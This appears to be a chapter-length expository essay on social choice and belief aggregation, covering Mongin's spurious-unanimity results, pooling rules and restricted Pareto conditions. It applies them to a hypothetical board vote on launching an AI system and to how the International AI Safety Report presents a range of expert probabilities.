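For more than two members, these results need technical conditions. Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, states them in a simpler framework where outcomes can include lotteries with known odds. The members' credences are independent if nobody's credences are a weighted combination of the others'. Their utilities are independent if nobody's utilities equal a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant.

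| What is independent | Weak Pareto principle | Strong Pareto principle |
|---|---|---|
| Credences | The group's utilities copy one member's | Impossible unless all members have the same utilities |
| Utilities | The group's credences copy one member's | Impossible unless all members have the same credences |
| Both | One member supplies both | Impossible |

If members' credences are independent, the group must copy one member's utilities, and if their utilities are independent, it must copy one member's credences. The proof below explains why the result is not the other way around. With two members, the conditions are simply that their credences differ and that their utilities differ by more than a change of scale.

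The theorems use the word "dictatorship," and Gilboa and colleagues were concerned that a governing party or a president might take them as permission to ignore minorities. They thought this would be a mistake, because the theorems depend on applying the Pareto principle to cases like the duel. If the principle applies only to options whose odds everyone agrees on, a group can average both its members' beliefs and their utilities.

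### A proof for two directors

Mongin pointed out that the proof applies the Pareto principle to one genuine agreement and one spurious agreement in turn. Here is a version with the two directors.

Suppose the company maximizes expected utility and satisfies the weak Pareto principle. When the directors agree on the odds, as they would for a coin toss, Harsanyi's theorem applies, so the company's utility is a weighted sum of theirs. Suppose for now that the weights are equal.

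The directors genuinely agree that they want the company to pay for a new hospital, which is worth 2 to each of them whatever else happens. The company must want it too, and values it at 4 on its own scale. A transformed society with the hospital is worth 7 to Director 1 and −8 to Director 2, while a modest tool without the hospital is worth −3 to Director 1 and 2 to Director 2. The company values the first outcome at −5 + 4 = −1 and the second at −1, so it is indifferent between them.

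The spurious agreement requires an event whose probability the directors disagree about, such as the ratification of a treaty. Director 1 gives it 90% and Director 2 gives it 10%. The company can sign one of two contracts. Contract A leads to a transformed society and the hospital if the treaty is ratified, and to a modest tool if it isn't. Contract B swaps the two outcomes.

| | Director 1 | Director 2 | Company |
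|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of contract A | 6 | 1 | −1 |
| Expected utility of contract B | −2 | −7 | −1 |

Both directors prefer A, so the company must prefer A too. But the company values the two possible outcomes equally, so it must be indifferent between the contracts whatever it thinks about the treaty, which contradicts its preference for A.

The argument also holds for unequal weights. If both directors have some weight, the company's view of how much better one outcome is than the other lies between theirs. A shared benefit or cost of the right size will then make the company indifferent while the directors still disagree. The company can avoid this only by giving all the weight to one director. Suppose it is Director 1.

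The company must now copy her credences as well. Suppose it has her utilities but thinks the treaty has only a 50% chance. Someone offers a deal that is worth 1 to Director 1 if the treaty is ratified and −3 if it isn't. She expects 0.6, but the company expects −1. Director 2 may not like the deal, so suppose it also includes a sculpture for the lobby, which he badly wants and she doesn't care about. Both directors now want to accept. The company has Director 1's values, so the sculpture is worth nothing to it and it refuses. To avoid refusing deals that both directors want, it has to adopt her credence of 90%.

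The sculpture also shows why the strong Pareto principle rules out even a dictatorship. Director 2 wants the sculpture and Director 1 is indifferent, so the principle requires the company to want it. A company that copies Director 1 would be indifferent, which violates the principle.

The proof started with something both directors want, which independent utilities guarantee without an extra assumption. Mongin showed that if the members' utilities are independent, each member cares about some difference between outcomes to which everyone else is indifferent, as Director 2 does about the sculpture. They all therefore want a lottery that gives each member a chance at their own favorite.

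A more serious reservation is that the contracts are impossible, because no company can make a treaty determine whether society is transformed. Savage's framework requires a group to rank every way of attaching outcomes to events, including impossible ones, and someone could deny that a rational group must have preferences about all of them. The launch vote doesn't need impossible contracts, but it does need an agreed way to compare the directors' utilities. The theorems don't need that comparison because they cover so many options.

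### Two escapes that don't help much

With three or more members, the independence conditions can fail, and then the group may satisfy every requirement without a dictator. Suppose one director cares only about profit, another cares only about safety, and a third cares about the sum of the two. They put the chance of rapid AI progress at 20%, 40% and 80%, respectively. The company adds their expected utilities with weights of 1, 3 and 1.

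Profit counts for 1 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 1 in this sum if progress is rapid and 1 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 1 if it is slow. Safety counts for 3 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 if progress is rapid and 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2 = 2 if it is slow. The company therefore behaves like someone who thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance and whose utility is twice the profit plus four times the safety. None of the directors has those beliefs or values. The company still never goes against a unanimous preference, because everyone's expected utility has a positive weight.

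This works only because the third director's values are exactly the sum of the other two directors' values. If she also cared a little about the company's reputation, and the others didn't, this would fail. With more than two possibilities, the directors' credences would have to be related in the same way for every possibility.

The other way to avoid the impossibility is to let the value of an outcome depend on the circumstances in which it occurs. People who buy insurance often think this way, since money may be worth less to someone who has died than to someone who is alive. Mongin shows that if the company can do the same, adding up the members' expected utilities satisfies both the Pareto principle and the rest of expected utility theory.

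The drawback is that the company no longer has definite beliefs. In the launch vote, transformation contributes 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−10) = 3.5 to the sum of the directors' expected utilities, and a modest tool contributes 0.1 × (−3) + 0.9 × 2 = 1.5. The total is 5, so the company launches. It could explain this by saying that transformation has a 50% chance and is worth 7, or that it has a 10% chance and is worth 35. Both explanations lead to the same decisions, so if a regulator asked how likely the company thought transformation was, it could give either answer.

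Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991), in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, considered two people whose utilities vary with circumstances but can still be identified, so that their probabilities are definite. They found that the two can compromise only under very restrictive conditions.

### Whether opposed reasons add up to a reason

Mongin argues from three premises that a shared preference in itself gives a group no reason to act. First, a group needs a reason to rank one option above another. Second, the fact that people prefer an option is not in itself such a reason. Third, if the group has no views of its own, its reasons have to come from its members' preferences and the reasons behind them. The argument doesn't depend on any theorem, or on the assumption that a group should maximize expected utility.

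Suppose everyone prefers launching. By the second premise, that fact alone gives the company no reason to launch, so it has to look at why they prefer it. Director 1 thinks transformation is likely and would be good, while Director 2 thinks it would be terrible but is unlikely. These reasons conflict, and the premises give the company no way to decide between them. Mongin concluded that the shared preference commits the group neither to launching nor to refusing. If the company does launch, it must be because it has accepted one director's reasons, and the other director's agreement then gives it no further reason to launch.

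Cases like this are easy to construct from any event that one person thinks more likely than not and another thinks less likely than not, and any two outcomes that they rank in opposite orders. Both will prefer the option that yields each person's favorite outcome in the case that person expects, as the directors did with contract A.

Even a slight disagreement about probabilities is enough to produce a spurious agreement. If one director puts rapid progress at 32% and the other at 30%, they will also differ on the probability that progress is rapid, a lottery with a 27.5% chance comes up, or both. The first director puts this at 50.7% and the second at 49.25%, so they are on opposite sides of one half. Mongin points out that, in Savage's framework, any two people who have different credences and rank some pair of outcomes differently have infinitely many spurious agreements. This doesn't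 establish how often real boards vote on such options, and nobody seems to have counted.

The argument depends on what counts as a reason. Both directors could give the same reason for voting to launch, that the expected benefits outweigh the expected costs. Mongin recognized that whether people share a reason depends on how finely one divides reasons. He answered that in expected utility theory only probabilities and utilities can justify a choice, and the directors disagree about both. That seems right for a company deciding about AI, because "the benefits outweigh the costs" only reports the result of each director's calculation, and the company needs to know the probabilities and utilities behind it.

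The harder premise to accept is that the group cannot weigh its members' reasons against each other. A company that has agreed how to average credences and compare utilities can do this, and in the launch vote the calculation comes out against launching. Such a company treats the vote as evidence of what the directors believe and want, and bases its decision on the calculation.

### When there is no uncertainty

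Mongin thought spurious unanimity could occur even when everyone agrees on the facts. In a second version of his example, everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the traditional way of life and make life more convenient for the poor. The cynics, as he calls them, want the first effect and dislike the second, because people who are better off will demand more political influence. The sentimentalists want the second effect and regret the first. Each group thinks the effect it likes outweighs the one it dislikes, so both support the bridge. Mongin held that this agreement is no more binding than the one in the uncertain case.

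The bridge example is less convincing than the launch vote. Suppose each group gives the effect it likes a utility of 3 and the effect it dislikes a utility of −2. Each group then gets a total of 1 from the bridge, so any weighted sum of their utilities is also positive. Nobody will be disappointed, because everyone knows what they are voting for. Many ordinary compromises are like this, such as a budget in which each party wants one item and dislikes another.

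One of the directors is certain to regret the launch. If the system transforms society, Director 2 loses 10 and Director 1 gains 5. If it turns out to be a modest tool, Director 1 loses 3 and Director 2 gains 2. In both cases the loss is larger than the gain. The problem comes from combining opposed beliefs with opposed values, so someone can accept Mongin's verdict on the launch vote without doubting every compromise between people who want different things.

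### Whether the directors really disagree about values

In the launch vote, "a transformed society" counts as an outcome that one director likes and the other dreads. But how good or bad people consider an outcome often depends on what they expect to follow from it. Mongin's examples are a hole in the ozone layer, which is bad because of certain scientific facts, and a large fortune, which is worth much less to someone who knows he will die tomorrow.

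Suppose Director 2 gives a transformed society a utility of −10 only because he thinks it has a one in five chance of ending in disaster, while Director 1 thinks the chance is one in twenty. They may also disagree about how likely a modest tool is to be useful. In the table below, they have the same utilities for four more detailed outcomes.

| | Utility for both | Director 1's credence | Director 2's credence | Average credence |
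|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed society that flourishes | 10 | 85.5% | 8% | 46.75% |
| Transformed society that ends in disaster | −90 | 4.5% | 2% | 3.25% |
| Useful tool | 7 | 5% | 67.5% | 36.25% |
| Useless tool | −13 | 5% | 22.5% | 13.75% |
| Expected utility of launching | | 4.2 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

With these numbers, both directors still vote to launch. A transformed society is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−90) = 5 to Director 1 and 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−90) = −10 to Director 2, so their expected utilities are still 4.2 and 0.8. The directors now have the same values and disagree only about facts, so averaging their credences gives the same result as their unanimous vote. The company should launch, although in the less detailed version no credence could justify launching.

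Under geometric pooling, the expected utility over the four outcomes is about −0.3, so the group still would not launch, much as the Acme board would have turned down a bet that every member wanted. When the directors' values are the same, the choice of pooling rule matters again.

A company should find out why the directors value the outcomes so differently before it rejects their unanimous vote as spurious. If Director 2 fears losing control of the technology, he is making a forecast, and the company can examine his evidence. If he values the way people live now and would dislike even a successful transformation of society, more evidence won't settle the matter. These two reasons are hard to separate in practice, and a director may not know how much of his dread is a prediction.

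A company can only ask this question if it learns the directors' credences and utilities separately. Mongin describes an insurer who consults a panel of experts to choose between new policies. If the insurer doesn't know how to find out the experts' probabilities, it can only ask them to rank the policies and then combine the rankings. Mongin counted it as an advantage of combining rankings that it requires so little knowledge. For a decision as important as launching a powerful AI system, asking the directors for their credences and utilities separately seems worth the trouble.

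### Risks that everyone accepts

The most persuasive defense of the unanimous vote is that people may run risks they all accept. Suppose the directors have heard each other's forecasts and neither has changed their mind. If the company refuses to launch, each director gets something they think is worse. The company can't justify the refusal to Director 1 by pointing to the risk that the system will be only a modest tool, or to Director 2 by pointing to the risk that it will be transformative, because each has considered that risk and accepted it.

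Ordinary bets have this structure. Two friends who bet $10 on a football match both want the bet only because they disagree about who will win. If losing $10 hurts the loser a little more than winning $10 pleases the winner, the bet lowers their total utility whoever wins, but few people would want to forbid it.

This defense is strongest when the people who agree are the only ones affected. But it establishes less than the Pareto principle does. The friends' right to bet with their own money is a good reason not to stop them, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to think the bet is good or to help arrange it. Gilboa and colleagues make this distinction about the duel. They argue that society should not use the men's agreement to justify it, not that it should not take place.

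A board that has to decide what is best for a company needs a view about whether launching is a good idea, not only about whether to interfere with the directors. If the two directors own the whole company and the launch will affect nobody else, they might reasonably say that they are entitled to go ahead whatever the board thinks.

A transformed society would affect people who have no vote in the company. If Director 1's 5 and Director 2's −10 measure how good that society would be for the directors themselves, the vote doesn't take anyone else's interests into account. If they measure how good it would be for everyone, the directors are judging what other people should be exposed to, and their own willingness to take the risk doesn't mean those people consent. A unanimous vote is a weaker reason to act when the voters are responsible for others than when they are looking after their own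 interests.

The defense would be stronger if everyone affected agreed to the launch, each with their own forecast, because the case would then be more like the bet. But a single objector would break the agreement, and future generations can't be asked. Requiring universal consent would also make it hard to justify holding the system back, since someone with a disease it might help to cure would have as much right to object to the delay as someone else would have to object to the launch. Most decisions about AI would then have no acceptable option, including doing nothing. Governments often impose risks on people who disagree, and their authority to do so comes from democratic legitimacy.

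Including outsiders can make launching look better or worse. Suppose a typical outsider would gain 8 from a transformed society and 2 from a modest tool, and the company counts the outsider's utilities equally with the directors'. The totals become −5 + 8 = 3 and −1 + 2 = 1, so launching is better than not launching in both outcomes. If the outsider would instead lose 4 in a transformed society and gain nothing from a modest tool, the totals are −9 and −1, so launching is worse in both. The directors would vote to launch whichever utilities the outsider had.

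## The launch vote under weaker unanimity rules

Under Mongin's theorem, a company must choose between acting like one rational person and respecting every unanimous vote of its directors. Most proposed solutions keep the company rational and require it to respect fewer unanimous votes. None of these solutions requires it to follow the launch vote, but they differ on other votes, including some much like it.

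### Agreement about results

The simplest restriction is to count unanimity only when nothing is uncertain. According to Mongin and Pivato's *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* (2019), Ross Starr and Peter Hammond, the economists who first described the conflict, thought a group had to keep either the ex ante criterion or the ex post criterion in full. Hammond became the best-known defender of the ex post criterion.

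An ex post company has to respect its directors' unanimous preferences between results. It ranks uncertain options using its own credences, so it may go against the directors' unanimous preferences between those options.

In the launch vote, the directors disagree about both results, so the company has to weigh their utilities against each other. If it adds the utilities with equal weight, it refuses to launch.

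But the ex post Pareto principle requires only that the company's utility rise when some director's rises and nobody's falls, so the company need not add up the directors' utilities. A company that gave nine tenths of the weight in each outcome to whichever director had the higher utility would value a transformed society at 3.5 and a modest tool at 1.5, and it would launch.

The main objection is that the company's credences need not depend on the directors'. If the directors had the same values and both put the chance of disaster at 1%, an ex post company could still use 50% and refuse a launch they both wanted. A defender can reply that a forecast should follow the evidence, and that the directors' agreement is only part of it.

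### Agreement about the odds

In 2004, Gilboa and colleagues proposed the restricted Pareto condition. It applies only to options where the members agree on the probability of each possible result, as they would for a coin toss. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. Gilboa and colleagues proved that a group that maximizes expected utility satisfies this condition exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted average of their probabilities.

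The result for utilities is Harsanyi's theorem. The result for beliefs is more surprising, because the condition covers only events whose probabilities the members agree on. Suppose both directors think a treaty has a 50% chance of ratification. They are then indifferent between winning a prize if it is ratified and winning the same prize if it isn't. The company must be indifferent too, so it must also give ratification a 50% chance.

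Now suppose Director 1 gives each of two events, X and Y, a probability of 30%, and Director 2 gives each 60%. Let Z be the event that a fair coin, independent of X and Y, lands heads and X happens, or lands tails and Y doesn't. Director 1's credence in Z is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.7, and Director 2's is ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.4. Both are 50%, so the company must also give Z 50%, which is possible only if it thinks X and Y are equally likely.

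The company's credences therefore satisfy eventwise independence, which leads to linear pooling much as it did for the panel of forecasters. The theorem allows negative weights, but slightly stronger conditions rule them out.

The launch vote doesn't bind the company under this condition, because one director gives a transformed society a 90% probability and the other gives it 10%. If the company averages the directors' probabilities and utilities with equal weights, launching scores −1.5 and not launching scores 0. Gilboa and colleagues found a precedent in a 1968 textbook by Howard Raiffa. In his example, the experts all prefer one option, but their average probabilities and average utilities favor another. Raiffa thought the averages gave the right answer.

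The condition has the simplicity of linear pooling but also its defects. The company's credences depend on whether it averages its directors' credences before or after they update, so the stockbroker who exploited the Acme board could exploit this company too.

### Putting the directors on one scale

The restricted Pareto condition doesn't settle how much each director's utilities count. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) derives a rule that does. The rule rescales each person's utilities so that their worst outcome is 0 and their best is 1, adds the rescaled utilities, and uses the plain average of everyone's credences. Economists call this way of combining utilities relative utilitarianism.

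| | Director 1 | Director 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed society | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Modest tool | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Not launching | 0.375 | 0.833 | 1.21 |

Launching scores 1 whatever the company's credence and not launching scores 1.21, so the company doesn't launch.

Brandl's rule follows from six axioms. The most distinctive requires the company's ranking to move with a director's, but only when disagreement about facts does not affect the comparison. Suppose the company is indifferent between two options, and one director is indifferent among all options. If she comes to prefer the first of the two, and her credences about the results of both match those the company already had, the company must then prefer the first option too.

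Under another axiom, the group's ranking of a set of options cannot depend on directors' opinions of options outside the set, if all the directors consider each outside option exactly as good as one in the set. The remaining four axioms are milder, requiring for example that the rule treat all directors alike and that no director impose their beliefs on the group.

The theorem assumes at least three members and four outcomes, so it doesn't strictly cover two directors. But the rule ignores the beliefs of anyone who is indifferent among all the outcomes, so adding a third director like that would change nothing.

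The rule's weakness is that the scale depends on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose the company adds a great revival of traditional crafts, which is worth 30 to Director 2 and 0 to Director 1, and which neither launching nor refusing would bring about. Because Director 2 values the revival so highly, his scale now runs from −10 to 30, and he loses influence over the launch. A modest tool falls to 0.3 on his scale and not launching falls to 0.25. Launching scores 0.65 and not launching scores 0.625, so the company launches.

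A defender could say that every comparison between people needs some convention, and that this one at least treats everyone alike. The company would still have to agree on the list of outcomes before anyone knew whom the list favored.

### A credence that would justify the vote

*No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) argues that two people who swap an apple for a strawberry because they like different fruit are not making a mistake, but if they trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be wrong. The paper therefore counts an option as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and some single set of probabilities, which nobody has to hold, would justify that preference for everyone.

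The launch vote fails this test, because Director 1 needs a chance of transformation above 3/8 and Director 2 needs one below 1/6.

The criterion doesn't rank launching below not launching, though. It only implies that the vote isn't enough to show that launching is better, so the company needs some other reason to refuse. Its advantage is that a regulator who knows the directors' votes and utilities can apply it without asking for anyone's credences.

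Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, objects that the shared probabilities can be absurd. In Qu's example, Alice and Bob consider buying a pillow for $90 and betting on its filling. If it is goose down, they will resell it for $150 and share the profit. If it is feather, Alice pays the whole price and gives Bob $10. If it is polyester, Bob pays the whole price and gives Alice $10. Both think there is a 10% chance of goose down, but Alice thinks there is an 80% chance of polyester and Bob thinks there is an 80% chance of feather, so each expects to gain $1.

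The bet passes the no-betting test because they would both want it if they both gave goose down 70%, feather 20% and polyester 10%. But they agree that the chance of goose down is only 10%. At that figure, their combined expected result is a loss of $75, so at least one of them must expect to lose, whatever they believe about the other fillings. The bet therefore fails Qu's stricter criterion, which requires the shared probabilities to match the members' own wherever the members already agree.

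The same thing could happen in the launch vote. Suppose both directors think there is a 1% chance that the system will discover a cure for cancer, which each values at 20. If they were nearly certain of the cure, both would want to launch, so the vote would pass the no-betting test. It would fail Qu's test, because the directors still need incompatible credences about the other 99% to agree on launching. The drawback of Qu's test is that the regulator has to find out what the directors believe.

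In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson raise a different problem with the original criterion. It may be too narrow when the people involved don't have a single probability for each event.

### Complementary ignorance

Besides spurious unanimity, Mongin and Pivato raise an objection they call complementary ignorance. Sometimes people agree on the odds of a result only because each lacks information that another has. This happened in the urn example, and also when the laboratory and the evaluator each found one of two weaknesses.

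Restricting unanimity to agreed odds doesn't help. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* shows this with an example in which three people each rule out different possibilities. In a version with two directors, their AI system has behaved strangely in a test, and they know that the cause is either one of three harmless bugs or an attempt at sabotage. They start with the same credences, and then each privately rules out two of the bugs.

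| Cause | Both at first | Director 1 later | Director 2 later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging bug | 30% | 75% | 0% |
| Network bug | 30% | 0% | 75% |
| Hardware bug | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Sabotage | 10% | 25% | 25% |

Both directors put the chance of sabotage at 25%, and both value a launch at 10 if the cause was harmless and −20 if it was sabotage. Each therefore expects 2.5 from launching and votes for it. Because they agree on the values and the probability, the stronger forms of the restricted Pareto condition, which cover strict preferences as well as indifference, require the company to launch. The company also launches under Brandl's rule. The vote passes the no-betting test and Qu's version of it, because a shared credence of 25% in sabotage justifies launching. But the two directors' findings, taken together, are consistent only with sabotage.

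A company that had all the credences in the table could work this out without seeing any evidence, because each bug gets zero credence from at least one director. Marcus Pivato and Élise Flore Tchouante, whose paper gives the three-person example, argue as part of their objection that anyone who knows enough about the members' beliefs to apply the restricted condition already knows enough to combine their private information, which linear pooling then hides. A linear pool gives sabotage a probability of 25%, while a geometric pool gives it 100%.

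The directors could avoid the mistake by talking to each other. But people can also agree on the odds for conflicting reasons, even when nobody has private information. Dietrich imagines people who all believe that Brexit harms the British economy, some because they think the government's advisers said so and tell the truth, and others because they think the advisers denied it and are mistaken. Dietrich calls a preference that rests on such a belief indirectly spurious.

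### Agreement about everything

Dietrich proposes that the group must follow a unanimous preference only when its members assign the same probabilities to every event, including the events their reasons depend on. He calls this condition minimal Pareto. He also requires the group to update by conditionalization when everyone learns the same thing, and he requires that small changes in members' preferences not cause jumps in the group's.

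He proved that when members' values stay fixed, the only rules that meet these conditions add utilities and pool credences geometrically. If values can change, each member's weights can depend on the members' values but not on their credences. The restricted Pareto condition allows the weights to depend on both values and credences.

Dietrich illustrates the difference with a new version of the duel. The first man thinks he is probably stronger. The second thinks his own weapon is probably better and, unlike the first, doesn't mind dying. Both want to fight, but a group that averages their credences and utilities gives the duel an expected utility of −0.75. Then both men learn that the weapons are equally good. If the group averages their new credences, the duel scores −0.19 and the group still opposes it. If the group instead updates its earlier averaged credences, the duel scores 0.08 and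 the group favors it. With geometric pooling, the duel scores 0.01 whether the group pools before or after updating.

In the launch vote, geometric pooling also gives a transformed society a probability of 50%, so launching again scores −1.5. Dietrich's theorem doesn't apply when there are only two possibilities, because learning that one is false makes the other certain, whether the group updates before or after pooling. Averaging credences therefore also meets his conditions in such cases.

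The usual objection to geometric pooling, that the result depends on how finely the group divides the possibilities, applies here too. Dietrich answers that an ideally rational group would use the most detailed possibilities there are. He admits that no real group can do this, but he thinks linear pooling is also unstable in practice, because people who consider a new possibility often revise their old credences, which changes the average.

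### Settling the values and leaving the beliefs open

Another response to complementary ignorance is to stop deriving the group's beliefs from unanimity. Mongin and Pivato divide uncertainty into two kinds. People agree on the probabilities for the first, such as a lottery draw, but not for the second, such as the effects of a new AI system. Mongin and Pivato require the group to follow a unanimous preference when only the first kind of uncertainty remains, and keep the ex post criterion for everything else.

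Under these conditions, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The group has definite probabilities for the effects of the AI system, but the theorem doesn't connect them to the members' probabilities. This version therefore avoids both spurious unanimity and complementary ignorance.

The drawback is that someone has to say in advance which uncertainties are of which kind. Pivato's *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence* (2022) avoids this by counting only unanimous preferences that would last as evidence keeps arriving. The agreement in the launch vote would not last, because Director 2 would change his vote if the evidence pointed strongly to a transformed society, and Director 1 would change hers if it pointed to a modest tool. Pivato again concludes that the group must add up utilities, and the group's beliefs need only meet a weak condition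 of compatibility with the members' beliefs.

Pivato and Tchouante use a source of agreement that doesn't require waiting. Two people can disagree completely about tomorrow's temperature and still both give about a 10% chance to its twelfth decimal digit being a 7. Henri Poincaré used a similar argument to explain why people with different ideas about how a roulette wheel works agree on its odds. If the group must follow unanimous preferences over options that depend on such digits, then in the limit where disagreement about the digits vanishes, it must add up its members' utilities. Private evidence about the weather doesn't change anyone's view of a late enough digit, so this agreement doesn't come from complementary ignorance.

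In the launch vote, adding utilities with equal weights is enough for the company to refuse. In most decisions, a company with settled values would still need a forecast, and these theorems would let it assign a 50% probability to an event that all its directors put at 1%. Pivato and Tchouante consider this freedom an advantage. How to weigh people's interests is an ethical question, while how likely something is depends on evidence, so they see no reason for one theorem to answer both. They offer a separate, optional condition for beliefs. If options have only two possible results and everyone agrees which result is better, the group must share any unanimous preference between the options. For members who maximize expected utility, this condition again leads to linear pooling.

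### Two directors who trust different safeguards

The proposals agree about the original launch vote, but two changes to the case make them disagree.

In the first, Director 2 values a modest tool at 7 instead of 2. Both directors still vote to launch, for the same opposed reasons. But if both had a credence of 40% in a transformed society, launching would now have an expected utility of 0.2 for each of them, so the vote passes the no-betting test. Under equally weighted averages, launching scores −0.25, because the company's credence is 50%, not 40%. Under Brandl's rule, launching wins narrowly, because the rule rescales Director 2's larger range of utilities to a smaller one, so his dread of a transformed society counts for less.

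In the second change, the directors have the same values but trust different safeguards. A launch is worth 10 if at least one of two safeguards works and −50 if both fail. Director 1 gives monitoring a 90% chance of working and containment 10%. Director 2 reverses the figures. Both think the safeguards succeed or fail independently, so each puts the chance that both fail at 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. Each therefore gives launching an expected value of 4.6.

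Dietrich's rule gives a very different answer. The geometric average of the directors' credences is 9% for each of the four possible combinations of working and failed safeguards. After rescaling, each combination has a 25% chance, including the one where both fail, so launching scores −5.

The table uses equal weights except where a rule sets its own.

| | Original vote | Modest tool worth 7 to Director 2 | Different safeguards |
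|---|---|---|---|
| Linear averages of beliefs and utilities | Refuse (−1.5) | Refuse (−0.25) | Launch (4.6) |
| Brandl's rule | Refuse (1.00 against 1.21) | Launch (1.00 against 0.96) | Launch (1.82 against 1.67) |
| Dietrich's rule | Refuse (−1.5) | Refuse (−0.25) | Refuse (−5) |
| No-betting criterion | Vote doesn't count | Vote counts | Vote counts |
| Added utilities, beliefs left open | Refuse | Launch if transformation is below 44% | Launch if failure of both is below 17% |

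In the safeguards case, the restricted Pareto condition depends only on whether the directors agree on the odds of a good or bad result, which they do. Minimal Pareto also depends on the beliefs behind those odds, about which they disagree completely. Dietrich conjectures that no rule can both update consistently and satisfy the restricted condition unless one member supplies all the group's beliefs.

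Whether the company should launch depends on why the directors disagree. If one director understands the safeguards and the other doesn't, the chance that both safeguards fail is 9% whichever director is right, and refusing to launch would be a mistake. If each director is overconfident about a favorite and both safeguards really have an even chance of working, that chance is 25%. Both explanations fit the directors' unanimous estimate of 9%, so the company should test the safeguards separately before relying on it.

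A company that averages its directors' credences would respond inconsistently to such a test. If monitoring fails, Director 1's credence in disaster rises to 90% and Director 2's to only 10%, so their average becomes 50%. But the company's earlier credences implied that it should move to 18%.

### Votes that don't reveal beliefs

A company that lets the value of an outcome depend on the circumstances can follow every unanimous vote, but it has no definite beliefs of its own. Mongin and Pivato's other compromise is a limited version of this, in which the company assigns probabilities only to the uncertainty that everyone agrees about. They acknowledge that this compromise remains open to spurious unanimity, and a company that adopted it would launch in the launch vote.

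The same idea is a problem for the proposals that throw out spurious votes, because it blurs the line between spurious and genuine ones. Here is another pair of directors:

| | Director 1 | Director 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in a transformed society | 50% | 50% |
| Utility of a transformed society | 9 | −2 |
| Utility of a modest tool | −0.6 | 3.6 |
| Expected utility of launching | 4.2 | 0.8 |

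These directors vote as the originals do. If the value of every other result is also rescaled in the same way in each circumstance, they make the same choices about everything else. But they agree on the odds, so the restricted Pareto condition now requires the company to launch. Someone who sees only the directors' choices can't tell the two pairs apart without assuming that a result is worth the same in all circumstances.

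An earlier draft of *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* reports that, for reasons like these, the economists Darrell Duffie and Yves Sprumont rejected weakening the Pareto principle. Sprumont developed rules that keep the full principle and combine the members' preferences directly, but a group using these rules no longer maximizes expected utility.

One way to recover definite beliefs is to ask people what they would choose if they held certain given credences. Comparing those answers with their actual choices separates what they value from what they expect. Mongin applied this method, due to Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, to the directors' problem and found that the impossibility returns. If the company respects unanimity in both the real and the hypothetical choices, it must copy one director's relative probabilities across all circumstances where the directors'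 values differ enough.

Mongin illustrates the qualification with two vacationers who want different activities in good weather and don't care what they do in bad weather. The result then constrains the group's probabilities only among the kinds of good weather. He also doubts the method, because a person may find it meaningless to ask what she would prefer if her beliefs were different.

A company can find out what its directors believe more easily by asking them, since a director who says 90% is reporting a credence of 90%, not 50%. Checking the answers with bets is harder. If Director 2 expects money to be nearly worthless in a transformed society, he will bet heavily on the system being a modest tool even if he thinks transformation quite likely, so his bets will overstate his confidence that the system will change little.

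## An expert panel that reports a range of probabilities

A panel can also publish its members' probabilities without combining them. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), mostly does this. More than 100 experts contributed, including advisers from over 30 countries and international organizations. The report reviews evidence published before December 2025.

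The report uses four scenarios for the period to 2030 from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization. Progress might stall, leaving AI systems that are quick but unreliable at tasks that take people hours. It might slow, with AI systems becoming useful assistants. It might continue, so that they can complete many professional tasks that take a person a month. It might accelerate until they match or surpass people at cognitive work. Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible but don't assign them probabilities.

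Where the panel has numbers, it reports them side by side. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would make six years' worth of progress in two. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. For scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems, the panel gives no number. It writes that expert opinion "varies greatly" because experts disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and how people will deploy them.

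The panel's procedures don't include any pooling. Under the rules for the first edition, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair should seek consensus among the advisers. If they can't agree, the chair decides the text, and advisers who still object can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The chair also has final responsibility for the second edition. The report makes no policy recommendations, so its writers never need a single number to act on, but a government that reads it may.

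### Deciding with a range

Elkin and Pettigrew describe a way to turn such a disagreement into a group opinion. If one person gives a claim a probability of 20% and another gives it 40%, the group's opinion can be the whole interval from 20% to 40%. This interval contains every weighted average of the two numbers, so the group has in effect pooled linearly without choosing the weights.

A group that reports an interval gets the same result whether it updates before or after pooling, unlike a group that uses a linear pool with fixed weights. Suppose one expert puts the chance that an AI system's safeguards will fail at 5%, and another puts it at 40%. A test result that is twice as likely if the safeguards will fail as if they will hold moves the experts to 9.5% and 57.1%. If the group instead updates every probability between 5% and 40%, it gets the same interval.

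The interval doesn't settle what to do. Suppose a successful launch is worth 5, a launch whose safeguards fail is worth −20, and refusing to launch is worth 0. If the safeguards fail with probability p, launching has an expected utility of 5 − 25p, so the break-even risk is 20%.

| Chance that the safeguards fail | Expected utility of launching |
|---|---|
| 5% (first expert) | 3.75 |
| 15.8% (geometric pool) | 1.06 |
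| 22.5% (linear pool) | −0.63 |
| 40% (second expert) | −5 |

Under a rule due to the economist Truman Bewley, a group prefers one option to another only if it has higher expected utility under every probability in the set. Here launching is better at 5% and refusing is better at 40%, so the rule doesn't rank them. Another rule ranks options by their lowest expected utility across the set. That is −5 for launching and 0 for refusing, so the group refuses.

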